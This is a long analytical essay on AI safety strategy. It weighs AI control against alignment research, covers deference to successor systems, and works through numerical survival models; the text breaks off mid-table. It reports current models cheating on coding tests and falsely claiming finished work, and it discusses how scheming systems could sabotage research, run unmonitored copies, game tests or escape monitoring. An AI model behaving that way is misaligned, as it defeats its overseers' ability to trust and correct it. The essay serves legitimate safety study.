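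One commenter objected that no technical research can fix a reckless or disorganised company. Wentworth replied that organisations find it much easier to act well in a field that people understand. Ordinary engineers and regulators can rely on electrical engineering, for example, without working it out themselves. This is a good reason to seek a deeper understanding of alignment, but that understanding won't help if superintelligence arrives first.

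Wentworth also doubts that lessons from early systems will carry over to later ones. He imagines a successor whose written reasoning is as long as the record of an entire simulated society. People could not read it all, and spot checks would miss the context. Some part of it would probably discuss deception even if the whole system were well aligned. He thinks adding more stages to the model does not help, because each generation would have to solve the alignment problems of the next.

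### Slop without scheming

It may seem odd that a system could help build a superintelligence but not do good alignment research. In the discussion of *anti slop interventions*, Abram Demski's essay responding to Wentworth, one commenter argued that an AI that produces slop is simply a weak AI, so its ideas for improving itself should also sound good but fail.

Demski answered that developers can quickly test the immediate effects of an improvement. If an AI suggests 1,000 changes to a training method and only 20 work, the company can try them all and keep the 20. But it has no comparable way to find 20 workable proposals for aligning a superintelligence among 1,000. He added that some improvements that pass the first tests may cause trouble later. He had watched a software developer call a new AI tool magical and then lose nearly all enthusiasm over a few hours of using it. He expects future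 tools to impress people for months before they notice the faults.

The commenter still thought slop was the wrong thing to emphasise. Aligning a superintelligence is harder than building one, so early systems will probably fail to solve the problem in time. They might produce slop, scheme, or honestly answer "I don't know", but the result is the same if someone builds superintelligence anyway. Demski considered an honest "I don't know" much better, though that depends on whether companies would stop when they heard it.

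*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) develops the slop argument in more detail. It assumes that the AI research agents are not scheming and that there is no sabotage. The difficulty comes from tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One important task is deciding what experiments on today's models imply about a more powerful system that nobody can safely test.

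Human research contains errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the agents' errors to be harder to find. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no human would think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing the test's purpose to the model taking it.

A company can also reach the wrong conclusion from studies that are individually sound. Suppose it initially thinks a new model is equally likely to be safe or scheming. It then receives ten papers, each with a result that is twice as likely if the model is safe as if it is scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds of safety become 1,024 to 1, and the probability of scheming is about 0.1%. But if they all rely on the same unproven theory of how models behave, they might together provide no more evidence than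 one paper. The odds would then be 2 to 1, and the probability of scheming would be about 33%.

Current models already misrepresent their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Because the tasks were impossible, these rates are not typical of ordinary use. Many such errors are still fairly easy to catch.

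Ryan Greenblatt, who works on control at Redwood Research, reported similar problems in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026). When he gave Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and 4.6 models large tasks that were hard to check, they often skipped the difficult parts and implied they had finished. If he asked whether they had followed all the instructions, they typically answered that they had not. He suspects they picked up these habits in training, where graders rewarded work that looked good. He does not think they were pursuing a coherent hidden goal.

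Greenblatt expects these habits to lead to "Slopolis", his name for a period in which even highly capable AI systems do poor work that looks good. He now thinks this is the most likely situation around the time AI research becomes fully automated. At the start of 2025, he expected blatant cheating to be the main problem. He says his concern is similar to Wentworth's, but he is more optimistic that some employees will notice the problem and that remedies will help.

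Companies may fix some of this for their own reasons, but it is unclear how much. In *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), Carlsmith takes some comfort that difficulty in evaluating work also holds back profitable uses of AI, which gives companies a reason to address it. But he thinks alignment research may be unusually hard to evaluate. In April 2026, Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that the specific behaviour he had seen would be greatly reduced within a year, but he thought similar problems would very probably persist on tasks where experts often disagree. Anthropic has reported that automated researchers can reduce common failures such as deception and sycophancy, but it judged them on failures it could measure.

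Greenblatt's essay also gives reasons not to treat slop and scheming as alternatives. He expects scheming to become a serious worry as systems grow more capable, and sooner if they start to reason or store memories in a form people can't read. Slop might also lead to scheming. If training rewards models for gaming their tests, while companies select models that behave well with customers, a schemer meets both requirements. It games the tests to avoid being changed, and behaves well elsewhere so that people will trust it with more power.

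### Shlegeris's reply and the crux

Buck Shlegeris called Wentworth's essay a reasonable account of the limits of control, but he did not think it justified giving control less than about 20% of all safety research effort. He mainly argued that preventing early scheming systems from escaping or sabotaging research on a large scale is "quite robustly good", meaning it helps under many different assumptions about what comes next. He saw this as common sense and felt that sceptics bore some of the burden of proof. He had not published a detailed estimate of the benefit, which would require difficult forecasts, such as whether an escaped system might push companies into building a superintelligence they could not control.

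Shlegeris also saw control as broader than Wentworth did. He included getting useful research out of scheming systems, although researchers had mostly studied the simpler problem of preventing sudden catastrophes. He added that control would deal with some dangers that do not involve scheming. The attack on Hugging Face may be an example, since better restraints could have stopped the agents whatever their motives.

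However, Shlegeris does not count getting good research from non-scheming systems as a control problem. This does not refute Wentworth's main story, because the company could still receive slop even if control worked perfectly.

Shlegeris suggested asking a system the same question twice in different words and requiring an explanation each time. He thought even a brilliant liar would struggle to give consistent wrong answers. Wentworth replied that a system could give the same wrong answer every time without inventing anything, if the mistake is a natural one or most human experts already believe it. This problem can arise even if the system doesn't intend to deceive. Shlegeris strongly disagreed that the problem would be hard to mostly solve.

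About eight months later, Wentworth explained why he had not answered Shlegeris's first comment. He felt that Shlegeris had accepted the limitations and then appealed to intuition. In his view, the crux was a question they had not debated. He expected scheming in early transformative systems to be either unlikely or easy to fix compared with other problems, while Shlegeris expected the opposite.

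Wentworth listed some of his reasons in an earlier comment. The decisive systems might arrive before there were huge numbers of AI systems as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann. Developers might still be able to catch schemers by reading their written reasoning, or the schemers might fail to cooperate with each other. The attack on Hugging Face weakens the last reason, because the agents cooperated on a large scale. It gives mixed support to the hope of catching schemers by reading their reasoning, because investigators studied the agents' written reasoning only after the attack.

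### Putting numbers on the two stages

One of Wentworth's commenters added numbers to his model and reached a different conclusion. The commenter assumed a 10% risk of catastrophe in the first stage and 99% in the second. An extra billion dollars would reduce the first risk to 5% if spent on control, or the second to 98% if spent on alignment. The chance of surviving both stages is the product of the two survival probabilities.

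| Extra spending | Survives first stage | Survives second stage | Survives both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 1% | 0.90% |
| $1 billion on control | 95% | 1% | 0.95% |
| $1 billion on alignment | 90% | 2% | 1.80% |

The commenter concluded that both were worth billions of dollars, since even 0.05 percentage points is a large gain when everyone's survival is at stake. That may be true, but someone with only one billion dollars still has to choose between them, and the gain from alignment is 18 times as large.

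These figures follow from a general rule. If the probability of surviving a stage is p, the odds of surviving it are p/(1 − p). The commenter assumed that each billion dollars roughly doubles the odds, to 2p/(1 − p). Converting back to a probability gives

2p / ((1 − p) + 2p) = 2p/(1 + p)

If the chance of surviving one stage is p, doubling the odds of surviving it multiplies the total chance of survival by 2/(1 + p). This factor is 1.98 for p = 0.01 and 1.05 for p = 0.9, so the same improvement in the odds raises the total chance more when it is made in the riskier stage.

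The ranking reverses if the first stage is riskier, for example if the chance of surviving it is 70% and the chance of surviving the second is 80%.

| Odds doubled by | Survives first stage | Survives second stage | Survives both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 70% | 80% | 56% |
| Control | 82% | 80% | 66% |
| Alignment | 70% | 89% | 62% |

If Wentworth is right about where the risk lies, the rule supports him as long as doubling the odds costs the same in both stages. But suppose a billion dollars multiplies the odds of surviving the second stage by r. The probability of surviving both stages is then multiplied by r/(1 + (r − 1)p). With p = 0.01, this exceeds the 1.05 available from control only if r is more than about 1.05. So if a billion dollars improved the odds of aligning a superintelligence by less than about 5%, control would be the better investment, even with a 99% risk in the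 second stage.

If Wentworth's pessimism is justified and nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, the second stage is very dangerous, but progress on it may also take a lot of work. Redwood Research, by contrast, argues that controlling early transformative systems needs no fundamental breakthroughs.

Returns also diminish, because each doubling raises p and so makes the next doubling in the same stage less valuable. With the commenter's figures, the odds of survival start at 9 to 1 in the first stage and 1 to 99 in the second. Someone who always funded the more valuable doubling would spend the first $10 billion on alignment and then alternate between control and alignment. After $16 billion, control would have received $3 billion, or 19%, which is close to Shlegeris's 20%. With a budget of only $5 billion, control would receive nothing. In the second example, where the two stages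 are about equally risky, the money would be split roughly evenly from the start.

### When one stage affects the other

Multiplying the two probabilities assumes that control has no effect on the second stage. Its supporters mostly hope that it will have one, because early systems that can't sabotage alignment research may do it well. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the early systems scheme. With their honest help, the chance of surviving the second stage is 20%, and if they sabotage the research it is 2%. Without control, the average is

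0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 2% = 14.6%

Control that prevented all sabotage would raise this chance to 20%. That multiplies the chance of survival by 1.37, before counting any benefit in the first stage. The commenter's figures gave a multiplier of only about 1.05. But if the early systems produce only slop, the chance stays at 2% whether or not they scheme, so control doesn't help in the second stage. The value of control therefore depends heavily on whether AI can do good alignment research.

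Alignment work can help in the first stage too, by making early systems less likely to scheme. One commenter thought Wentworth had given too little weight to the possibility that systems between the first transformative ones and superintelligence in capability would produce evidence of danger convincing enough to make people slow down. Shlegeris added that caution would be easier if people were not also dealing with an escaped AI.

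The boundary between the stages is blurry. Shlegeris thinks control methods probably also reduce the risk from "moderately superintelligent" systems, although how long they would keep working is uncertain.

### Could control suppress useful warnings?

Controlling early AI systems may increase the risk from later ones. Jan Kulveit argues in *AI Control May Increase Existential Risk* (2025) that the world already has many ways of resisting a takeover by a single agent. Most takeover attempts that control prevents would therefore have failed anyway, but they would have frightened people. With control, the company running the system might announce only that its safety measures had worked as designed. People would then be less prepared for a later system that control could not stop.

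Kulveit compares control to a dam that holds back the floods expected every one, five or ten years but not the 50-year flood. Because of the dam, people feel safe and build houses near the river, so the 50-year flood does more damage than it would have without the dam.

A defender of control replied that people are more likely to get evidence of misalignment if they look for it. Many of the best strategies for a scheming system, such as running an unmonitored copy of itself inside the company or sabotaging research, would never be visible to the public, so only the company's safeguards could catch them. Escape is the main exception, but it would be a useful warning only if the escaped system caused obvious damage while having almost no chance of taking over. The defender thought this combination unlikely.

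Kulveit expected incidents of all sizes and doubted that any company would shut down after privately catching its model misbehaving. He pointed out that aviation became safer because fatal accidents forced governments to act on problems people in the industry already knew about. Another commenter thought it wrong to let a medium-sized catastrophe happen to sway public opinion. Kulveit answered that he was not advocating deliberate warning shots.

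The two-stage calculation suggests when the objection is strongest. Suppose control removes all public warnings, and that without control there is a 20% chance of a warning that doubles the odds of surviving the second stage.

| Survival by stage, without control or a warning | Total with a chance of a warning | Total with control |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 1% | 1.08% | 0.95% |
| 70% and 80% | 57% | 66% |

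Control does harm in the first row and a lot of good in the second, so Kulveit's objection is most serious for people who agree with Wentworth that the later risk is much larger. The objection also depends on companies keeping failed attempts secret. If companies had to publish convincing evidence of each attempt, people could have both the protection and the warning.

OpenAI's response to the attack on Hugging Face gives some support to Kulveit's view, but the company paused training only briefly, which suggests that even a serious public incident may not change a company's plans for long.

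### Speeding up capability research

Another objection is that companies would use controlled systems to build superintelligence as well as to study alignment. As the previous section explained, speeding up both equally would leave alignment no further ahead. Shlegeris answered that the same objection applies to anything that gives AI developers more options. He still thinks it's a good bet to develop methods that let companies get more useful work from AI at a given level of risk.

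Eli Lifland suggested that scheming systems might sabotage safety research more than capability research, partly because clear measures of progress make poor capability work easier to spot. Suppose uncontrolled schemers would do capability research at 90% of their full speed but safety research at only 40%. Stopping the sabotage would make superintelligence arrive in 90% of the time it would otherwise take, but safety research would go 2.5 times as fast, so 2.25 times as much of it would be done before superintelligence arrived.

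Lucius Bushnaq, another of Wentworth's commenters, doubted that schemers would target safety research, because a future superintelligence might be as dangerous to them as to humans. They might therefore want alignment research to succeed, at least for their own purposes. He would have been more comfortable with control if its supporters had also included a pause in development in their strategy. Shlegeris replied that Redwood Research already recommends that companies be very wary of building AI far beyond human level.

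Work on reducing slop, the obvious alternative to control for someone who accepts Wentworth's argument, faces the same objection. A commenter on Demski's essay argued that the ability to form correct ideas about complicated subjects is what AI still needs to become superintelligent, so every day gained for safety would also bring the danger a day closer. Demski agreed that the research would probably speed up capabilities. He compared it to giving a reckless teenager magic shoes that improve both speed and judgement. The teenager might reach a cliff sooner but would be more likely to stop in time.

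Capability research also has an advantage that neither approach removes. A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research* pointed out that capability researchers can recover from a failure and try again. They can also measure success by a simple metric such as revenue, while alignment researchers have to rely on human judgement, which may be wrong.

### Is it wrong to coerce AI systems?

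Bushnaq also had a moral objection to control, which he worried could mean building "a vast surveillance and enslavement apparatus" to make huge numbers of unwilling AI systems work. He was prepared in principle to accept something terrible if it would save the world, but not if it would fail. His moral objection therefore depends partly on his doubts about whether control works.

Shlegeris was sympathetic to the concern, but said the methods that interested him did not seem wrong unless it is bad to frustrate an AI's desire to take over. This is a good answer for a system that objects only to being unable to seize power, but it is less convincing for one that does not want to do the work at all.

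Greenblatt considered that case and thought developers should try to find out what AI systems want and satisfy it where they can, for example by keeping a system's weights so they can compensate it later. If a system would refuse to work even for the best compensation people could offer, he thought the situation would already be bad and control would not make it notably worse. He conceded that control would weaken the system's bargaining position. If AI systems have interests that matter morally, this is a real drawback, because a company with effective control would have less reason to offer them good terms.

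Paying a system could also make it easier to control by giving it less reason to go rogue. This works only if the system believes that people will keep their promises, and another commenter thought developers still needed to work out how to make those promises credible.

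## How long can control and alignment each last as systems improve?

Control that works on the first transformative systems may not work on their successors. Some researchers argue that it must eventually fail, whatever methods developers use. Even if they are right, control may still be worth having while it lasts. Alignment methods may also stop working as systems improve, so the choice between the two depends partly on which would last longer.

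### Arguments that control must fail

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy makes the broadest claim in *On Controllability of AI* (2020). He concludes that humanity can't stay completely and safely in control of a superior intelligence while benefiting from it. He thinks humanity can at best make AI safer, and that partial safety is not enough when everyone's survival is at stake.

Yampolskiy argued in an interview that keeping a superintelligence safe forever is like building a perpetual motion machine, and *Why They Disagree* (2025) sets out his premises. In his view, the task would be like writing the most complex program in history without a single bug and then keeping it bug-free for a century or more, which nobody has done with any complex program. A system that can rewrite itself makes this harder, because it could store parts of its code where nobody can check them. And while people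 can recover from most computer security failures, they could not recover from one that caused extinction.

The comparison goes too far, because the laws of physics rule out perpetual motion but no known law requires a program to contain a fatal bug. His premises support the weaker conclusion that nobody could be certain of permanent safety. If the risk of catastrophe were 0.01% a year, safety would not be guaranteed, but humanity would have about a 99% chance of surviving a century. As the arithmetic of traps showed, even permanent survival is possible if the risk falls fast enough.

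Yampolskiy also studies the worst case, a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself. He reasons that anyone who could control that system could control easier ones. This is true, but easier systems could still be controllable even if the hardest one isn't. Similarly, no program can determine whether any given program will eventually stop, yet programmers can prove that many particular programs do. Yampolskiy accepts that people can fully control a program that plays tic-tac-toe, and he leaves the cases in between, which include early transformative systems, for later work.

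His claim doesn't favor alignment over control, because his use of "control" includes shaping a system's goals. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that nobody can fully verify alignment. A system may pass every test and still fail on a case just outside them. Having a more capable AI check the system leaves the same problem, since someone must then check that AI. Developers could make checking easier by limiting how many steps ahead a system plans, but the system then couldn't foresee the long-term consequences of its actions.

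*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) cites Ashby's Law, a principle from cybernetics, as a reason to think that a controller needs at least as wide a range of possible behaviour as the system it controls. For example, if a machine can go wrong in eight ways that each need a different remedy, an operator with four remedies can't always keep it working. But the operator could modify the machine so that it can go wrong in only four ways. Similarly, restricting an AI to yes-or-no answers leaves it with two possible outputs, however intelligent it is, but also makes it much less useful. The law therefore suggests a trade-off between usefulness and control, but it doesn't show when control will fail.

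Some evidence suggests that a stronger system's fixed advantage over its overseer becomes harder to manage as systems improve. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) estimates that, at one fixed capability gap, weaker AI systems would successfully oversee stronger ones in 9% to 52% of cases, depending on the task. The estimated success rates were lower when the stronger systems were more capable.

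### Does training favour resistance?

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that training itself pushes AI systems to resist restrictions. Developers can't write down exactly what they want, and training doesn't produce a system that perfectly achieves what they write down, so the result always differs somewhat from what they intended. Stronger optimisation can make that difference more harmful. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

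For example, suppose developers pick whichever candidate model scores highest on a test, and one model in every 1,000 has found a way to get an extremely high score without doing what the developers want. With 10 candidates, they have about a 1% chance of picking such a model, and with 10,000 they are almost certain to pick one. How bad the problem gets depends on how often very large errors occur compared with very good models, and developers usually don't know this ratio.

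Maier and colleagues then apply this to control. Restrictions close off some ways of getting a high score, so training favours systems that get around them. They conclude that nobody can find out in advance how capable a system must be before control fails, and that developers should therefore limit optimisation, for example by stopping training early.

As with reward hijacking, evading a restriction earns more reward on average only if it succeeds often enough. Training would therefore discourage evasion in systems that developers often catch and encourage it in systems they rarely catch. This supports the worry about controlling very capable systems more than it supports the general claim that optimisation makes control fail.

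The argument also relies on instrumental convergence, which the power-seeking theorems do not prove for trained systems. The mathematical results behind it cover particular families of probability distributions. Maier and colleagues say only that the worst kind of Goodhart failure is a plausible default.

Developers probably can't predict exactly when control will fail, but they can make rough estimates by attacking their own safeguards. Redwood Research warns that these estimates are likely to understate the risk. If the tests suggest that a scheming system would have less than a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, Redwood thinks the real figure is probably 5% to 20%, because the testers may have missed some attacks. A company that relied on such tests would need to stop well before they showed that control was failing.

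### What supporters of control expect

The main supporters of control also expect it to fail eventually. Google DeepMind's *GDM AI Control Roadmap* (2026) predicts that control will become infeasible for vastly superintelligent AI. It treats control as a necessary second line of defence for systems at or moderately above human level, in the hope that people can use those systems to develop AI they can trust.

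Control requires humans, and weaker AI systems that they trust, to check the work of the most capable systems. Redwood Research is optimistic that they can do this if the gap in ability is small enough, but pessimistic about wildly superintelligent systems, whose actions the checkers might not understand even after months of study. It expects AI to become very dangerous and transformatively useful at around the same time, and uncontrollable only later. Its strategy depends on AI becoming transformatively useful before it becomes uncontrollable.

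*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) is more optimistic. It argues that the immediate danger comes from an AI's access to critical infrastructure, not from its intelligence. A system that could persuade an engineer to do anything would still not get access if the engineer couldn't grant it alone. For many physical tasks, it would also need knowledge that only slow experiments could provide. In a simplified simulation, such barriers greatly reduced the advantage of even an extremely intelligent system.

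However, these barriers can't stop an AI that gets around them before anyone responds and can immediately use whatever it seizes. A superintelligence might do that, especially in computer systems, where it would not have to wait for physical experiments. The simulation therefore supports the claim that control will last longer more strongly than the claim that it will last forever.

It is also possible for AI to pull ahead of control without control failing. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines the capability-control gap as

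G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

where C_AI(t) stands for what AI systems can do at time t, and C_control(t) for people's ability to govern them. Neither has an agreed measure, and a growing gap does not by itself mean that control is inadequate. A company that uses a far more intelligent model to sort photographs may widen the gap without adding much danger. A less capable model could be harder to control if it managed a country's payment system.

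### How useful is temporary control?

Even if control is certain to fail eventually, it may be very likely to work for long enough. With a constant 2% risk of catastrophe each year, the chance of surviving n years is 0.98ⁿ.

| Years | Chance of survival |
|---|---|
| 1 | 98% |
| 5 | 90% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 50 | 36% |
| 100 | 13% |

If control had a 2% chance of failing each year, the probability of failure would approach 100% over time, but a company that needed control for only five years would have about a 90% chance of success. Over 50 years, it would probably fail. A risk that is unacceptable in a permanent arrangement can therefore be tolerable during a transition, though even a 10% chance of catastrophe is very high by the standards of other industries.

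Assuming a constant risk is too optimistic if systems keep improving. If the annual risk starts at 2% and doubles every year, the chance of surviving five years is 49%. But the risk depends on how capable the systems are, which people can influence. If developers stopped increasing capability in the second year and the annual risk stayed at 4%, the chance of surviving five years would be 83%, so control is more useful to people who are willing to stop increasing capability before control fails.

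Redwood's figures suggest that such a delay may be necessary. Redwood thinks the gap between the first transformatively useful AI and the first uncontrollable AI could be as short as six months to a year if companies develop AI as fast as possible. In one of its examples, a company takes three months to set up its safety measures and then needs to do research that would ordinarily take 30 years. AI that makes research 30 times as fast would finish that work in a year, so the whole project would take 15 months, which is three to nine months longer than the gap.

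Redwood hopes that people can hold off building uncontrollable AI for several years. It expects a small group of leading developers to be one to three years ahead of others that would pose a large risk, so the leaders could spend some of that time on safety without falling behind. The example also shows why they might not need much stronger AI. If the AI were 100 times faster, so that it sped up research 3,000 times, the research would take about four days, but the setup would still take three months. The total time would fall only by a factor of about five, and the faster AI might be far more dangerous.

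### The control window and the alignment window

In 2026, Alec Harris argued that researchers should put about eight times as much effort into alignment as into control, based on a comparison of how far each can extend the range of AI systems that people can use safely.

Harris defines the control window as the range of capability in which AI could take over if nobody had done control research, but can't because of that research. He illustrates this with an invented scale on which an AI needs 200 points of capability to defeat default safeguards. If a reasonable effort at control raises this threshold to 225 points, the window is 25 points wide. A wider window lets people get more useful research from the AI inside it. It also helps if the window comes later, because the AI there is more capable.

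The alignment window is the equivalent range for alignment research. Harris thinks researchers often expect alignment methods to work on a superintelligence but control methods to work only on early systems. Alignment that lasted just long enough to get useful research from early systems would be valuable for the same reason as control. One reader said this argument had made him reconsider his preference for control, because he had been applying this double standard.

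Harris expects the alignment window to be wider than the control window. Taking over the world is very hard, so an AI at 200 points must already be good at solving unfamiliar problems. Each further improvement in control has to work against an even more capable opponent that is looking for weaknesses. Alignment researchers deal with training data and algorithms, which do not become cleverer or plot against them in the same way.

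He also expects the alignment window to extend further. Language models first learn by imitating text and examples, which he thinks makes them fairly easy to align, and he thinks it would take a lot of reinforcement learning (training with rewards) to undo that. But according to PulseAugur's *Power-seeking agents will likely be developed*, a summary of another essay by Harris, he expects developers to use more reinforcement learning on long tasks, and he expects this to make models more likely to seek power. If so, the alignment window could close sooner than his comparison suggests.

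One commenter thought he had reversed the opponents that alignment and control face. Alignment researchers train directly for the behaviour they want, so training may produce that behaviour without the intended motives. Control researchers can avoid training a system against their monitoring methods, and then they have to outwit only the system itself. The commenter expected control to keep working long after alignment had failed, at least if good training data did not make systems aligned by default. Harris considered a similar objection and thought people overstated the pressure that training puts on alignment.

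The width of the window in points also doesn't measure how long people spend inside it. If capability grows by 50 points a year, a 25-point window lasts six months. If AI has sped up progress to 200 points a year, the same window lasts about six and a half weeks. If developers pause at 210 points, it lasts at least as long as the pause. A narrow control window could therefore be enough if people used it to slow down, and even a wide alignment window could pass too quickly to help much.

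### Where the ratio of eight to one comes from

Harris estimates that 5–6% of technical AI safety researchers work on control and 20–25% on alignment, about four times as many. He guesses that if the fields were the same size, extra work on alignment would be about four times as valuable as extra work on control. Because control is smaller and more of its best ideas remain unexplored, he values extra work on it somewhat more, but he expects it to run out of good ideas about twice as fast as alignment.

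A simple formula reproduces his answer. Suppose a people work on alignment and c work on control. If the value of an extra person in each field is inversely proportional to the field's size, that value is proportional to 4/a in alignment and to 1/(2c) in control. These are equal when a = 8c. The ratio depends on the two guesses.

| Value of alignment work relative to control, at equal size | How fast control runs out of ideas | Best ratio of alignment to control |
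|---|---|---|
| 4 times | Twice as fast | 8:1 |
| 4 times | Equally fast | 4:1 |
| 2 times | Twice as fast | 4:1 |
| Equal | Twice as fast | 2:1 |
| Equal | Equally fast | 1:1 |

Halving either guess gives 4:1, roughly the present ratio. Harris says an error of a factor of two would not be serious, so his argument is at most a mild criticism of how researchers currently divide their time. He would also prefer the extra alignment researchers to come from other fields, such as interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models), rather than from control.

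Mark Xu, an alignment researcher, used the same principle and reached a very different answer. In *Alignment researchers should think hard about switching to working on AI Control*, he says people should move between the fields until one more unit of research in either would reduce the risk by the same amount. His "naive" guess was a split close to 50/50 among his readers. Redwood Research likewise argued in 2024 that control deserved at least a similar investment to alignment. These answers differ mainly because people disagree about how useful each kind of work is, and nobody has measured that.

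### Replies to Harris

A commenter who agreed that alignment should have more people suggested three or four times as many rather than eight. AI companies already want to improve the alignment of their near-term models, partly because customers prefer well-behaved ones, so outsiders working on the same problems may add little. However, companies neglect some kinds of alignment research.

Harris accepted that he had left this out of his calculation. His eight-to-one ratio of alignment to control work was for the whole field, including companies. If companies put 16 times as much work into alignment as into control, and outsiders did about as much research as companies, outsiders would need a ratio of only about five to one to bring the total to eight to one. The eight-to-one ratio therefore doesn't directly apply to someone choosing a career outside the companies.

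Another reply was that Harris's definition starts the control window too late, because it includes only AI that could take over without control. An AI well below 200 points can't take over but might still sabotage alignment research. Control could prevent that sabotage and so leave people better prepared for later systems.

Control methods may also help with systems that are only partly aligned. One commenter imagined a model that cheats on 10% of hard-to-check tasks, such as alignment experiments. If monitoring reduced this to 2%, researchers could trust much more of the model's work, even if the model had never intended to take over. This commenter preferred a ratio of two or three to one.

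Several people thought progress was easier to judge in control research than in alignment research. Harris was not convinced, because a real scheming system might use strategies that human testers had not imagined, and future models might work quite differently. A defender of control replied that its main advantage will come later, when developers can test their safeguards on the systems they plan to use. On this view, present research is partly practice for those tests. That is a good reason to develop testing methods now, but it does not make today's results reliable evidence about future systems.

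Control and alignment work may also interfere with each other. If developers treat models as enemies, later models may be trained on descriptions of this and might learn to act like the villains in them. Harris took this possibility seriously but did not think it justified abandoning control. Others thought a useful model would not be so easily influenced, and that developers could reduce the risk with little effort by being honest with models and explaining why they take precautions. The objection to control is speculative, but unlike most of his argument, it would count against using control at all, not just against spending more on it.

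### Could the danger peak before superintelligence?

Most of these arguments assume that alignment gets harder as AI becomes more capable. *Why Alignment Risk Might Peak Before ASI* (artificial superintelligence) suggests that alignment may get easier after a certain point. If the essay is right, studying the most powerful systems could lead people to underestimate the danger from earlier ones.

The argument starts with the idea that an agent can plan further ahead when its surroundings are more predictable. Controlling a complicated environment often takes less effort than predicting it. Early humans, for example, could grow crops even though they could not forecast where food would be. On this view, people developed technology largely to free themselves from the natural environment that had controlled their lives.

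During training, people control an AI's data, goals and hardware, so they play the part that nature played for early humans. The AI would therefore benefit from making people more predictable, which might mean controlling them. According to the essay, it probably wouldn't cooperate with them, because humanity as a whole often breaks its commitments and can't negotiate as a single agent. Later systems would deal with a wider world in which people were only one of many sources of uncertainty, so the pressure to control them would fall. Alignment risk would be highest when AI was capable enough to understand and influence people but still depended on them.

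Several steps in the essay's argument are weak. Farming shows that control sometimes takes less effort than prediction, but the essay presents the general claim as a conjecture. Its comparison with humans also seems to count against its conclusion. As people became less dependent on nature, they kept controlling it, clearing more forests and damming more rivers because they had more power and more uses for what they took. An AI that no longer depended on people might similarly have less reason to manage them but more reason to take their resources.

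The theory is also hard to test because it predicts that AI will start hiding its misalignment at about the time it learns to model people well. Both finding misalignment and failing to find it could therefore seem to support the theory. The essay acknowledges this problem and proposes a partial test. Researchers would train one model with reinforcement learning and another on examples until they were equally capable, then compare how often each tried to manipulate its human supervisors. A higher rate in the reinforcement learning model would be some evidence for the proposed mechanism, but it would not show that the risk later falls. In reply to a comment, the author said this mechanism was probably not the main cause of misalignment.

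If alignment risk did peak early, control would be more valuable, since it would be available when systems were most misaligned. But the risk of catastrophe might still be higher later. Suppose 30% of early systems would try to take over and control stopped 90% of those attempts, while only 10% of later systems would try but nothing could stop them. The risk would be 3% from an early system and 10% from a later one. The essay predicts that existential risk will keep rising with capability, because people would have to compete with AI for the same resources.

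## Can the first transformative systems align their successors?

Even supporters of control expect it to fail eventually, so a plan that starts with control needs a way to move beyond it. The usual proposal is deference, which means letting AI systems do safety work and make decisions without humans checking most of what they do. People would control the first transformative systems, use their work to develop systems that humans can trust, and then let those systems take over making AI safe.

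Developers might have only months to carry out this near-term plan, but its success depends on much later systems. The trusted systems will build successors, which will build their own, and people will be too slow to check most of the work, so the plan succeeds only if each generation aligns the next, up to the most capable system anyone builds. This is a practical version of the tiling agents problem, with trained networks in place of formal proofs. An analysis of the first transformative systems covers only the first handover, while an analysis of superintelligence omits the help that earlier systems could give.

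### What people would hand over

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026) describes deference as handing AI systems virtually all the work of developing and aligning their successors. The systems would also deal with outside dangers, such as rival AI projects and engineered diseases, and decide on strategy, including when to make AI more capable. People could still correct the systems or shut them down, and would make the long-run decisions that depend on values, such as how to govern the Earth.

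Under full deference, people trust the systems with everything and have no control to fall back on if the systems are hostile. Under partial deference, a company might, for example, trust AI systems to do alignment research while humans still decide strategy, or trust them on some tasks and apply control to the rest. Partial deference is safer where humans have better judgement, but it causes long delays once the systems work much faster than the people they have to wait for.

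Redwood expects the first trusted systems to be imperfect, but hopes they will be in a "Basin of Good Deference", where they are aligned, wise and competent enough to make their successors better in all three respects. Small initial faults would then shrink over the generations. Redwood is fairly confident that something like this basin exists, but less sure how hard it is to reach. It guesses that good enough initial systems would have more than a 90% chance of managing the risks with a lead of perhaps a month over outside dangers. It warns that deferring in a rush would be extremely risky, and would much prefer more time.

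### What the systems would need to be like

Redwood's target is systems with roughly the ability and judgement of the best human experts in safety research, which would not have to be better than humans at everything. These systems are most likely to lack skills that are hard to test, such as working on confusing conceptual problems, anticipating new dangers and making strategic decisions with little feedback. Companies have stronger commercial reasons to improve AI at coding than at these skills. If the skills lag behind, a company could have dangerously capable systems before it has any that it can trust to do safety research, so Redwood wants developers to work on these skills early.

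Redwood's standard for alignment is that the systems behave like a group of "relatively virtuous safety researchers". They should accept correction and shutdown, avoid seeking power, and try hard even when nobody can tell whether they did a task well. They would also have to stay this way through a great deal of work, since Redwood imagines thousands to hundreds of thousands of copies, each working at about 50 times human speed for months. Four months at that speed equals nearly 17 years of work at human speed, so a mistaken idea would have plenty of time to spread between copies.

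One objection is that human experts disagree so much about AI safety that expert-level judgement can't be good enough. Redwood replies that bad choices within the range of thoughtful experts might make the work take several times as long, but would usually not be disastrous. It names Daniel Kokotajlo and Nate Soares among the people whose judgement would probably suffice. This reply is less convincing when the disagreement is about whether to build the next system at all. An AI with the judgement of Soares, who expects current methods to end in human extinction, might refuse to continue when an AI with a more optimistic expert's judgement would go ahead, and at least one of them would be making a very serious mistake.

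### How developers might establish trust

Redwood would rely mainly on tests of behaviour.

| Test | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
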